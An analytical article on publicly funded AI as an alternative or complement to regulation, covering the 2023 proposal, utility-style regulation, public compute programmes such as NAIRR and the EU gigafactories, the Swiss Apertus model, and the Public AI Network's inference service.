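# Public AI: publicly owned AI infrastructure as an alternative to regulation

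## The 2023 proposal and how it compares with regulation

Public AI is artificial intelligence that anyone can use and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. So far it is more a proposal than an industry. Private companies build and run the most capable AI systems, and most public policy on AI concerns how to regulate those companies. Supporters of public AI want the state to supply AI as well, much as it supplies schools, libraries and postal services.

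A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, such as translation or programming. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) and chose the word "foundation" because such models are central but incomplete. Other people build on them, and whatever they build inherits the model's defects. Compute means the processors and data centres that models need. Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Training is a large one-time cost for each model, while inference costs money for every request, so a government that offers AI to its whole population pays more as people use it more.

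The term "public option" comes from social policy. The *Introduction* by Alstott and Sitaraman to a collection of case studies defines it as a social good that the government provides alongside a similar private one. Americans know the phrase from arguments over health insurance, but public schools and swimming pools fit the definition too. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the two law professors distinguish "competitive" from "baseline" public options. A competitive option competes with private firms for customers, while a baseline option guarantees everyone a minimum and leaves people free to buy more. Much of the disagreement about whether public AI can work depends on which kind a government is attempting.

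### The situation in 2023

In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) proposed public AI to machine-learning researchers at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. ChatGPT was a year old, and a small number of companies ran almost all of the powerful AI systems that consumers could use, mostly on computers the companies owned. Vincent and colleagues wanted an institutional alternative to that arrangement. They also made the ethical argument that foundation models learn from the internet and from cultural material the public made, and that a public model would reflect where this material came from.

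Gansky, Martin and Sitaraman (2019) had made a similar proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Is Too Important to Leave to Google and Facebook Alone*. They wanted the US government to pool federal, state and local data and open it to registered users, after vetting them and barring uses such as personalised advertising. Users would access sensitive records through an interface that hid identities, while the government could release weather data in a form ready for training. The proposal also included much more public money for research, and public AI work on health, transport and energy, because most of the government's AI work was military. Gansky, Martin and Sitaraman conceded that none of this would stop large companies from collecting and using people's data.

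The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, is an American plan to give researchers and students shared computing power, data and support. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* traces it to a 2019 call by Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who directed Stanford's AI institute, and puts the cost of the eventual roadmap at $2.6 billion over six years. According to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), the plan was made because researchers outside well-resourced companies and institutions often had no way to do cutting-edge work.

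In Britain, Haydn Belfield wrote a 2023 briefing for the group Labour for the Long Term on a "Great British Cloud" and a national model, BritGPT. Vincent and colleagues cite it, along with work by AI Sweden, as an early step towards national versions of ChatGPT. They also list a Politico article in which Charles Jennings called for nationalising AI. Unlike a public option, which leaves private companies in business, nationalisation takes them over.

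NAIRR and the 2019 article were mainly about providing data, computing power and grants to people who build AI. Vincent and colleagues wanted public bodies to offer working models to everybody as well. They define public AI as "publicly accessible AI models funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies", but a page later they loosen this to "funded and/or provisioned". Joshua Tan, one of Vincent's three co-authors, joins all the conditions with "or" in a definition quoted in an essay published by Aspen Digital. That essay includes Empire AI, a partnership between New York State and its universities that supplies computing power for research and small businesses, as an example of public AI. Empire AI would probably not qualify if every condition had to hold, because ordinary New Yorkers cannot use it to ask a question. The looser definition covers more projects, but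 most of the benefits that Vincent and colleagues claim depend on the strict one, since a computing grant to a university gives citizens no say over a chatbot.

The 2023 paper sketches three possible institutions in a single sentence: a public option for language models, like the one some people propose for banking; a national AI agency, comparable to a national health service; and a set of library-like organisations offering self-service access to a variety of models, with help in using them. The banking idea has a precedent in the postal bank that the United States ran in the first half of the twentieth century. Mehrsa Baradaran, in the volume that Alstott and Sitaraman introduce, wants to revive it for the regions and customers that private banks have largely abandoned. Through a national AI agency, the state could employ the people who train the models, whereas a library would only have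 to choose, host and explain existing ones.

### Building AI compared with writing rules

Governments can already act on AI by restricting what companies do, limiting trade, enforcing competition law, offering tax incentives, or awarding grants and contracts. Vincent and colleagues compare public AI with these options on four counts, three of which favour public AI.

Their first argument is that building AI gives government expertise. Officials who only write rules get no practice in making the thing they regulate, while a public body that trains and runs models learns what a training run costs, how data goes wrong and what users do with the result. Even if a country regulated its AI companies like power companies, they write, there would still be "no replacement for actually building AI". The argument is plausible, and it also explains why they think public AI would improve regulation. But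 they give no example of a regulator that became better by building, and a regulator can also hire people who have built models elsewhere. How much a government learns also depends on who does the work. Some national approaches build public capacity and reduce dependence on contractors more than others do, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*. A ministry that buys a finished model and rebrands it learns mostly about procurement. *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer on public AI by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, recommends that the US government recruit technical staff and train civil servants so that it outsources less.

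Vincent and colleagues also consider governments particularly good at choosing vendors, since they already contract out large amounts of work to companies, nonprofits and universities. They cite the COVID-19 vaccines and the human genome project as cases where the state brought many organisations into one enterprise. This is in tension with the argument about expertise, because the more a government contracts out, the less its own staff build. The vaccine comparison is also generous to the proposal, because a vaccine contract ends with a product that a trial can test, whereas a language model falls behind its competitors within months and has to be replaced.

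A drawback of public AI is that people will ignore a public service unless it is good, or at least competitive with private ones. A government that offers a service also exposes itself to liability and other claims, costs that a regulator does not directly bear, and the law on who answers for a chatbot's output was unsettled at the time. According to the 2023 proposal, however, the risk depends on what else people in that country can use, and a service with few users might still train officials, support science and help to set standards.

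Experience with other public options suggests that the worry is justified. In a chapter that Alstott and Sitaraman summarise, Alison Hoffman argues that a public health plan would gain few users if people could not easily tell it apart from private plans, and that even a superior plan would suffer because people often choose badly among complicated offers. Alstott and Sitaraman also warn that a public option confined to people without political power can come to look second-class. A competitive public chatbot has to keep pace with companies that spend enormous sums on each new model. A baseline service is much easier to achieve because it only has to be good enough for what most people need, but it gives the companies little reason to change.

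Vincent and colleagues' last argument is that public AI allows more participation than regulation. They say that drafting rules for an industry is usually technical work done by a small elite, while anyone can use a public AI service and see what the government has done. They add that companies collect "democratic input" for models that remain undemocratic, whereas a public body can make such input binding through hearings, learning from citizens' use of the system, or a vote. This is the weakest of the four arguments. Using a public service does not give people control over it, and regulation is less closed than the comparison implies, since US agencies generally have to take public comments on draft rules. The real advantage is that public input can be binding, but Vincent and colleagues leave the mechanism to each country's political system. In *The Public Options Tool Kit*, a report for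 the Roosevelt Institute, Kahn (2026) warns that elections alone are not enough, because a corrupt administration can exploit a public option between them.

The 2023 paper, written for researchers, says that a national public AI programme would offer them more research opportunities than even the largest public funding proposals of the time. Universities would be partners in the programme, in the way that physicists share CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. No legislature had approved the budget this would require.

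The argument about transparency is more concrete. Outsiders could not examine the internals of proprietary models, and companies had become so secretive that a researcher might not know whether a product was one model or several, or which filters a prompt passed through. Audits under those conditions are easy to misinterpret. A public operator could open up the model itself and also give researchers transparent access to its outputs. Releasing a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, does not guarantee that access. The proposal acknowledges that complete openness can conflict with safety and suggests degrees of access.

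Vincent and colleagues expect public systems to serve as models for others and to set a minimum standard for the quality of AI services in a country. They are concerned about the neglect that poorer countries experience when one foreign company controls a widely used platform, and about industries, such as medical text processing, that come to rely on one model whose owner then changes its policies. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier explains that a public model offers a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies have to match or beat. A legal minimum binds every company whether or not it has competitors, whereas this baseline constrains companies only if their customers would switch to the public service, which depends on how good that service is.

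### "Alternative" and "complement"

The title of the 2023 paper presents public AI as an alternative to regulation, which overstates what the text proposes. Vincent and colleagues propose a substitute for depending on private suppliers, and they expect governments to go on regulating those suppliers. The abstract calls public AI "both an alternative and a complement" to the standard approaches, and the conclusion repeats both terms. The comparison section is headed "Comparison to other regulatory approaches", which puts public AI among the forms of regulation. The clearest use of "alternative" is in the introduction, where it means an alternative to a world in which private corporations maintain the models, "with or without regulation".

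Most later advocates have openly presented public AI as a complement to regulation. Schneier wants a public option as a counterweight to corporate AI, together with stronger democratic institutions to govern all AI. Diego Burga, a student of health policy, makes the case in his essay for Aspen Digital with evidence from health care. The United States and the Netherlands both spend heavily from public funds and let people choose among mainly private insurers, but the Dutch regulate more tightly and cap national spending. The Dutch pay less than half as much as Americans and live five years longer. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what caused the gap. If anything, it supports regulation, since both systems rely on public money.

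Whether public provision can stand in for a rule depends on what the rule is for.

| Aim of regulation | What public provision can do |
| --- | --- |
| Affordable access for everyone | Supply it directly, as long as someone pays for inference |
| Expertise inside government | Build it, if public employees do the technical work |
| A minimum standard of service | Set one through competition, if people would really switch |
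| Openness to researchers and auditors | Provide it for public models only |
| Limits on market power | Take some customers from dominant firms, but not forbid abuses |
| Redress for people harmed by a private product | Nothing |
| Restraint of a private developer of a dangerous model | Nothing direct |

The bottom row is the most serious case. Suppose a company trains a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A well-run public model would not change that system, but a licence requirement, a compulsory test or an order to stop might. Public provision could usefully contribute officials who understand the test results, but someone would still have to give them legal power over the company. On misuse, the 2023 paper recommends governing how a system is created over policing how people use it, but a public body can govern the creation only of systems it creates itself.

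A law regulating AI must define which models it covers, but a government can build a model without settling that definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on highly capable models, discusses in an appendix how a statute might define a foundation model. It considers the breadth of the training data and the range of tasks, and concludes that no available definition is fully satisfying.

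By late 2026 the United States had settled few of these matters by law. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that the Trump administration's accord with AI companies leaves them free to define the scope of their own oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe a federal government that relies on laws written for other industries and purposes, and they call for a new expert agency. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, cite an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter regulation. Schneier and Sanders argued for publicly built AI in 2023, but their 2026 platform puts restraint of the big companies first, including enforceable agreements on what data centres pay to the towns that host them. Such agreements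 could help a town whose electricity prices had risen, which a public chatbot would not do. The platform lists building AI that works for everyone as a separate plank.

A sceptic could object that if rules are what restrain dangerous or abusive companies, governments should write better rules and save the cost of building anything. Two of the four original authors answered this objection in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Taking the European Union's AI Act and export controls on processors as examples, the paper argues that regulation is "essential, but it is not sufficient". Rules can curb harmful behaviour, it says, but do little to guarantee that people have access to AI, can use it or can take part in shaping it. It argues that public AI creates those capacities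 from the start and gives regulators an example of good practice. It adds that governments can use public money as leverage by making access for auditors a condition of funding.

This version drops the word "alternative", which improves the reply. Sweden's GPT-SW3 is a fair illustration, since a ban on harmful conduct would not have produced a model built for Swedish and the other Nordic languages. Other parts of the reply are weaker. An audit condition applies only to developers who take the money, and the most powerful private developers may not need it. The paper's one example of the two approaches working together, Canada's SCALE AI, shows that a programme can fund both regulatory work and shared infrastructure, which few people would have doubted. Tan and colleagues also never compare costs. Someone who prefers regulation could accept all their claims about access and still think that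 the next hundred million dollars would do more good in a regulator's budget than in a data centre.

### Regulating private AI as a utility

The statement that regulation does little for access also overlooks public utility law, a very old branch of regulation that governs private companies supplying essential services. Universal access is one of its traditional purposes. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) explains how this law might apply to AI. Besides water and electricity, it has at various times covered railways, banks, telegraphs, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers never had a mechanical test for which businesses counted as utilities. They reasoned by resemblance, and Sitaraman lists the features that utilities usually share. Utilities tend to provide services that are inputs to many other activities and that customers cannot resell. Competition among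 them also tends to be weak, for example because one or a few firms can serve the market most efficiently, the service gains value as more people join, or switching costs are high.

Foundation models fit part of this description well. They are inputs to other work almost by definition, and companies sell them as services. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares them to electric infrastructure. Weak competition is harder to establish, since several companies sell capable models and prices have dropped quickly. The case looks stronger for cloud computing, which the model companies depend on. Sitaraman treats the choice of layer and the choice of legal tools as the two big questions.

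A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) describes the abuses that such rules would target. Microsoft, which has a financial stake in OpenAI, could give OpenAI better access to its cloud than it gives OpenAI's competitors. A model provider could charge outside developers more than its own business units. Microsoft's search engine might suggest a video game that Microsoft owns when a user asks for weekend plans. Cloud companies can also make it expensive for customers to leave. The traditional remedies include a duty to serve all customers, equal terms for customers in the same position, price controls, and bans on competing with the businesses that depend on the utility.

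Utility regulation has two large advantages over public provision. It binds private companies directly, whereas a public competitor can only hope to influence their conduct, and it does not require the state to build a model that anyone would choose to use. It can also secure access, which undercuts part of the reply from Tan and colleagues. Its weakness is that the company still makes the product. Schneier wants the public to influence decisions such as whether to train on copyrighted work and who gets served first when computing power runs short. A utility regulator could plausibly decide who gets served first. It would have more trouble with the training data, and it would need staff who understand how companies make such choices. Vincent and colleagues say that nothing replaces building models as a way to gain that understanding.

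Sitaraman has never treated public AI and regulation as rivals. In 2023 he and Tejas Narechania published a plan that combined utility rules, industrial policy and a public AI option, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*. The main result of a poll released with the plan, reported in Economic Security Project's *Research from Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Offers a New Framework* (2023), was that 75% of Americans agreed that the big technology companies should not have so much power and that someone should prevent them from controlling the AI industry. Advocates of the plan ran the poll, and the question combines two opinions, so the figure is better evidence of general concern about these companies' power than of support for any particular remedy.

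The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) defines public AI as both publicly owned and operated layers of the AI stack (the computing, data and models from which companies build AI services) and "public utility-style regulation of the private AI industry". Schneier and colleagues adopt this definition in their primer. Vincent and colleagues had compared public AI with utility regulation, so their title would make no sense under the Vanderbilt definition, which includes regulation in public AI. An American politician who endorses public AI may therefore have in mind a state-run model or a neutrality rule for Microsoft's cloud.

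## Public compute, data and models

A government that wants to supply AI itself needs processors, training data and a trained model. Public bodies have made the most progress on processors, because many countries already ran supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics.

### Compute

University researchers don't have enough GPUs, the specialised processors that can train a large model in weeks instead of years. Supercomputing centres ration access to them in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), which they award much as science funders award grants.

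The pilot of NAIRR, the American research resource, has worked this way since January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A team at a US institution writes a proposal of under three pages and shows how it calculated its request. At least two reviewers read the proposal in a roughly monthly round. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines, sometimes granting less than the team requested. The team hears within three months, has a year to use its computing time, and must publish what it produces. Every supplier, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee, but a team that asks only for government machines can keep its proposal hidden from the companies.

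The federally funded machines that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 GPUs of NVIDIA's H100 generation, spread over five systems, and a larger number of older GPUs. NAIRR shares some of these machines with another federal programme, which also allocates time on them. Companies contribute cloud credits and access to their models, but by January 2026 the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were "on pause". Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, reports in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is giving a million H100 hours, about as many as the 1,360 federal GPUs provide in a month.

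NAIRR is now turning from a pilot into a permanent programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, counts more than 800 research projects so far. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for coordination, a web portal, training and user support. A separate NSF programme, announced in August, puts $100 million into state and regional hubs. Both sums are much smaller than the $2.6 billion NAIRR's planners asked for. The research looks worthwhile. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a model that identifies crop pests, another that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and a study of whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Under the strict definition, though, NAIRR supplies only one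 input to public AI.

Two American states have started programmes. New York announced Empire AI in January 2024 with about $400 million of public and private money, of which the state was to pay up to $275 million. California created CalCompute in 2025 through SB 53, which also requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety practices. CalCompute is still mostly at the planning stage. The law sets up a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report by January 2027, but the cluster itself depends on separate funding from the legislature.

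Europe has built more. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together, puts the investment in its "AI Factories" at €2.6 billion. There are 19 of them in 16 countries, each attached to a supercomputer and open to companies as well as scientists. According to *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), an inexperienced company gets 5,000 GPU-hours after two working days, and a more experienced one can get up to 50,000 in four. Larger requests go to reviewers and can reach 2.4 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 270 GPUs running for a year. A start-up could use that to adapt an existing model to its own trade, for example, but not to train a leading model from scratch.

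The AI gigafactories are supposed to close that gap. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that one of the larger sites would be about four times as powerful as the biggest data centre in the EU today. The EU and member states are to provide €10 billion of the announced €30 billion and private investors the rest, but the chips will still come from America.

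The plan is only loosely public, because private consortia will finance, build and run the sites, while the governments commit in advance to buying computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU's commitment cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that the participating states must at least match it. Only €1 billion of EU money is firm, and another €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028. To help make the sites profitable, the tender lets the big global cloud companies sign up as anchor customers, and the services they run there may fall outside the project's sovereignty conditions. As Open Future points out, these are the companies whose dominance the project is meant to reduce. The sites are still only planned, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial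 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists a last deadline of 4 February 2027 for bids.

OpenAI and its partners said in January 2025 that they intended to spend $500 billion over four years on Stargate, a group of American data centres. NAIRR's full roadmap would cost about half of one percent of that, and the whole gigafactory programme, including private money, about 7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Stargate has to serve far more customers than the roughly 900 teams NAIRR serves. But no public programme has the budget to match the companies in every area.

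### The national security case and Lockwood's reply

The most ambitious American argument for closing the gap is about security. In a 2024 paper, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argues that when a government buys all its AI from a few companies, it gives them, and sometimes single individuals, power over national policy. Its example is Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. A sole supplier can also raise its prices. The paper adds that companies underinvest in work that earns little, such as improving veterans' benefits, and that the state needs its own models for safety research. It therefore recommends public data centres, public cloud services, organised public data and many more technical staff in government. It considers NAIRR inadequate because it is small and depends on donations from the dominant companies.

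Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, responded to the Vanderbilt paper in October 2024 with *A critique of the call for public AI*. He says hiring is the biggest obstacle. He dismisses the hope in the Vanderbilt paper for "more affordable mission-driven staff", saying that no such people exist in AI. In his view, a government would have to pay its engineers more than the president, and the slow pace and bureaucracy would still drive the best ones out. He thinks it is hopeless for governments to compete with the largest companies in training frontier models. He also points out that the federal science agencies already provide national computing through contractors and universities, and that much of the industry's software is open source, so governments can join in without building a separate version of everything.

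Two years later, his point about hiring still looks right, and NAIRR's new operations centre follows the arrangement he prefers, with universities doing the work under a federal award. His question about what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget also still looks relevant, since the federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. A centre that already has its award can probably keep running through a shutdown better than a government department could. The EU has a similar problem, because most of its share of the gigafactory money depends on a budget it has not yet adopted.

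Lockwood makes other points that have aged less well or were never strong. He attacks a plan for the state to make its own chips, but the Vanderbilt list of things to build starts with data centres. He doubts that a large technology company would ever withhold a product from the government over a disagreement. The pauses at NAIRR are much milder and may have mundane reasons, but they show that donated computing can stop. He also wrote that he would love to see one of the world's top ten supercomputers, at a government lab, train a trillion-parameter model to completion instead of running a few steps and writing a paper about it. Less than a year later, a Swiss public supercomputer in the top ten completed a full training run of a working model, though at 70 billion parameters it was well short of a trillion.

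### Data

The Swiss model, Apertus, is also the best available test of the questions about data that Vincent and colleagues raised in 2023. Despite the amount of text on the internet, little of it is text that a public body can use ethically and defend using in court, especially in smaller languages. Governments can supply some themselves. The EU funds open multilingual datasets, and NAIRR includes a secure environment where researchers can analyse confidential federal data without removing it.

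Vincent and colleagues asked whether a public developer must remove personal information, as the curators of the image collection ImageNet had done by blurring faces, and what objectionable material it should exclude. They also asked whether works used to train a public model must themselves be public, and whether owners should be able to withdraw theirs. They wondered whether a public body, because it serves the public interest, might have a better claim than a company to fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If someone finds an improper item after training, retraining the whole model without it could be very expensive, so Vincent and colleagues called for cheaper ways to edit a finished model.

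The Apertus team, from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, was mostly cautious about its training data. It replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and similar identifiers with placeholders before training, and filtered out toxic text. It excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied those opt-outs to copies of the web collected years earlier, before many owners had thought to object. It claimed no special rights as a public project. It did not require all the text to be in the public domain, but it published the code for rebuilding the dataset so that others could inspect its choices.

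The team also changed the training procedure to reduce verbatim copying. A language model normally learns by predicting every next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. For Apertus, the team left a small share of the tokens out of the error calculation, always the same ones for a given passage. A model trained this way tends to make mistakes when reproducing a long text because it never learned to predict the omitted tokens in that text, but its general command of the language is almost unaffected.

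The Swiss approach is weakest on removing personal data. People can ask the developers to delete their data, and the developers issue a filter that blocks it in the model's output. They advise operators to download the filter again every six months. The model itself still contains whatever it learned, and anyone can download Apertus and run it without the filter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least enforce a filter on every user, so openness makes this part of the public developer's job harder. Vincent and colleagues' fair-use question also remains open, since a project that honours every refusal never has to argue fair use.

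A developer that excludes sites that object to AI training has less text to train on than a competitor that takes everything, and it loses many of the better-edited sites. How much this matters depends on how good the resulting model is.

### Models

The team released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and followed it with version 1.5 in July 2026. It trained the original models on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and roughly 40% of the text was not in English. Training the larger one took around 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. The Swiss team published the weights, training code, intermediate versions and data recipe under a licence that permits commercial use. Most companies that publish a model's weights do not release the training data and methods.

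In the team's own tests of general language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and scored about two points below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. This was a respectable result for a first attempt by public institutions, but both rival models dated from 2024, so Apertus started about a year behind the open-weight models and further behind the private ones. The 2025 release was also not a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By then, the leading companies' best models all were. Apertus is a poor choice for writing software, though a reasonable one for tasks such as translating a letter into Romansh.

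The rest of Europe has divided its effort. Tan and colleagues list separate publicly supported models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, and conclude that the projects split limited public resources so finely that none had enough computing power for a frontier model. Later projects, such as EuroLLM and the Spanish-led Salamandra, each cover many languages, but there are still several of them. The largest is OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions with more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers. So far it has released many smaller reference models. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work on the project, call the models' quality "still unremarkable" beside Qwen, DeepSeek and other leading open models.

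The amounts of computing suggest that pooling everything would help Europe less than one might hope.

| Grant, training run or machine | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Largest regular EU grant to a company (2025) | 2.4 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | about 6 million |
| OpenEuroLLM, whole allocation | over 10 million |
| NAIRR's 1,360 newer federal GPUs, running for a year | about 12 million |
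| Meta's Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | about 31 million |
| One gigafactory of 100,000 chips, running for a year | about 876 million |

An hour on an older chip does less work than an hour on a new one, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the biggest pooled effort in Europe has about a third of the GPU-hours that one American company used on one model in 2024. A gigafactory could close this gap, since it could supply OpenEuroLLM's entire allocation in about four days. But its owners would have to choose to use it that way, and most of its time will go to paying customers.

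Companies have training methods and data as well as computing power. Vincent and colleagues noted in 2023 that a public model would need the private sector's latest methods, and asked how much a company could contribute while protecting its intellectual property. They suggested separating the methods and data used in training from the finished model, and looked to large open-source projects, where each company decides what to share. NAIRR gives a partial answer. Companies contribute computing time, software and access to finished models, which they already sell, and contributing them may attract future customers. NAIRR's list of resources does not include the companies' training methods or data.

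Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, so a public developer cannot easily train on them. Companies also keep the ratings and corrections that people produce while using their products, which are valuable for improving a model. A public model with few users collects little of this feedback, which makes it harder to improve and so harder to find users for. Vincent and colleagues allowed for a cheaper option, in which the public body adapts an existing open-weight model. This produces a better model, but the public has no say over what went into the original, and developers may stop releasing open-weight models. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open family.

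### Whether anyone uses them

Vincent and colleagues set the condition that public AI must be competitive. Tan and colleagues offer one measure of this, downloads in January 2026 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and OLMo 3-7B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had 170,000. CLAP, a model that links sounds to written descriptions, had 14 million. LAION, a German nonprofit, trained it on public supercomputers.

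Tan and colleagues take CLAP as evidence that nonprofits with public computing behind them can match private companies. The download figures are too rough to support that conclusion. One downloaded copy may serve a million people or never be used, and an automated system may download the same model every time it starts, which inflates the count for small components, such as CLAP, that developers build into other software. Download counts also leave out everyone who uses a model through a website, as nearly all members of the public do, and they do not measure quality. OLMo 3 was only about two months old at the time, and researchers use Pythia mainly to study how models learn. None of the four comes from a government, so the figures compare companies with nonprofits.

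CLAP's success suggests that public money goes furthest on models that are inexpensive to train and face little commercial competition. An audio model costs much less to train than a chatbot, and the large companies were not spending billions to win the audio market. Lockwood similarly says that the American government has been a great innovator mostly where nobody could make a profit, as with the moon landing. On this view, public bodies should build what the market neglects, such as scientific tools and models for languages with few speakers, rather than general-purpose assistants.

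Public models therefore fail the 2023 condition when compared with the best private ones, and no budget now proposed would change that before the gigafactories open. The case for them as a baseline service is better. Good models in 2024 could already do many of the things people ask of a chatbot, such as summarising a document or drafting a letter, and Apertus is about as good as those models. That may be enough for a school or a town hall that cares where its data goes, but someone has to keep the model running and replace it as expectations rise.

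## The Public AI Network and its service for running models

The Public AI Network is a coalition of researchers and campaigners who want public money and public institutions to support AI models after their release as well as during training. Public institutions that train a model usually move on to their next project once they have released it. According to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), the Network grew out of conversations in the summer of 2023 between Joshua Tan of Metagov, a nonprofit lab that designs institutions, Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project. They met at a conference on the decentralised web in California. The Rockefeller Foundation later paid for some of the organising, and by October 2025 the Network had over 350 members.

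Much of the Network's work is ordinary coalition work, such as weekly meetings, seminars and policy submissions. Public Knowledge's *Public AI Letter on National AI Action Plan* records one submission, in which members urged the US government to focus on building physical and digital infrastructure for public AI. The core group is small. Tan helped write the 2023 proposal, the Network's white paper and the 2026 ICML paper, and he leads the Inference Utility, the service that tests the ideas in those documents.

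### The white paper's three features

The Public AI Network's white paper *Infrastructure for the Common Good* (August 2024) defines public AI by three features. Public access means that everyone can use the system, free or at cost, and that its operator addresses barriers of language, geography and money as well as publishing the code. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control, through binding oversight that can make the developers change direction. The third feature, "permanent public goods", requires lasting funding and some protection against a private owner who might later close the service off.

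The Network demands permanence because of what happened with social media. Twitter and Reddit offered nearly free access to what looked like public spaces, and people put billions of hours into them before the owners restricted access to earn a return. The Network expects AI companies to do the same once their investors want profits. It also expects companies to call their products "public AI" while remaining gatekeepers, so it insists on all three features.

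None of this strictly requires a government. The white paper describes public ownership as the simple solution of the past and allows philanthropic money or partnerships with companies, as long as the funders cannot take control. The 2023 definition, under which public bodies fund, provide and govern the system, would exclude many such arrangements.

The Network also distinguishes horizontal platforms, which supply a single layer of the AI stack, from vertical platforms, which cover several layers and end in something an ordinary person can use. NAIRR, which supplies compute, and Sweden's GPT-SW3, which is a model, are horizontal because other people have to build on them. A vertical platform is more like the BBC, which both makes programmes and broadcasts them. The white paper's chart of existing projects listed "None, Yet" for public AI utilities of this kind.

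Supplying a single layer costs less and helps start-ups, but whoever owns the last layer deals with the users and collects the revenue. If a public lab lacks the computers to run its model, it has to release the weights for anyone to use the model. Commercial hosts can then charge for running it while the lab still depends on grants. A utility that supplies every layer could charge its users and put the income towards the next model, although it may cost as much to start as a traditional utility.

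### Why released weights are not enough

Tan and colleagues developed this point in the ICML paper, which first appeared in July 2025. Traditional open-source software spread because a competent programmer with an ordinary computer could run it, change it and share it. A large model's weights are useful only once someone pays for the GPUs to run them, adapts the model to its users, connects it to search and other tools, and keeps it online. They compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide.

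Their other argument is about the usage data that closed companies collect from their customers. When many hosts run an open model, each keeps its own share of this data, and the model's developer may see none of it. Coding assistants make the problem worse, because the cheapest subscriptions often work only in the company's own program, which can record how a programmer phrases a task, rejects a bad answer and fixes the bug. Volunteers who write open-source software with these programs also produce training data for closed models.

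Companies give capable chatbots away or sell them cheaply, and commercial hosts run open models at affordable prices. Many people would therefore say that the market already provides access, but Tan and colleagues answer that a company can withdraw what it offers. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, for example, and Meta's licence for Llama allows Meta to revoke it. They say they want public money to underwrite the existing hosts, not replace them.

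This answer is more convincing about free chatbots than about commercial hosting. Users lose a closed model when the company retires it, but if a host drops an openly licensed model, another host can put the same weights online, and a customer may only have to change a few lines of code. A better argument for public money is that no commercial host has much reason to keep running an unpopular model, such as one for a language with few speakers. But a government could pay an existing host to run such models instead of creating a new institution.

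Tan and colleagues respond to the argument that open source will catch up with the closed companies if everyone is patient. They point out that rich companies trained most of the strong open models, and say that extra public investment is "very unlikely to hurt", which is a low standard for spending public money. They also acknowledge that companies such as Meta would gain from publicly funded inference, because it would make the applications built on their models more valuable.

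### From question to answer

Tan's team, which confusingly calls itself Public AI, opened the Inference Utility on 2 September 2025, the day the Swiss universities released Apertus. The utility is the official host of Apertus outside Switzerland and also offers public models from other countries, including Singapore's SEA-LION.

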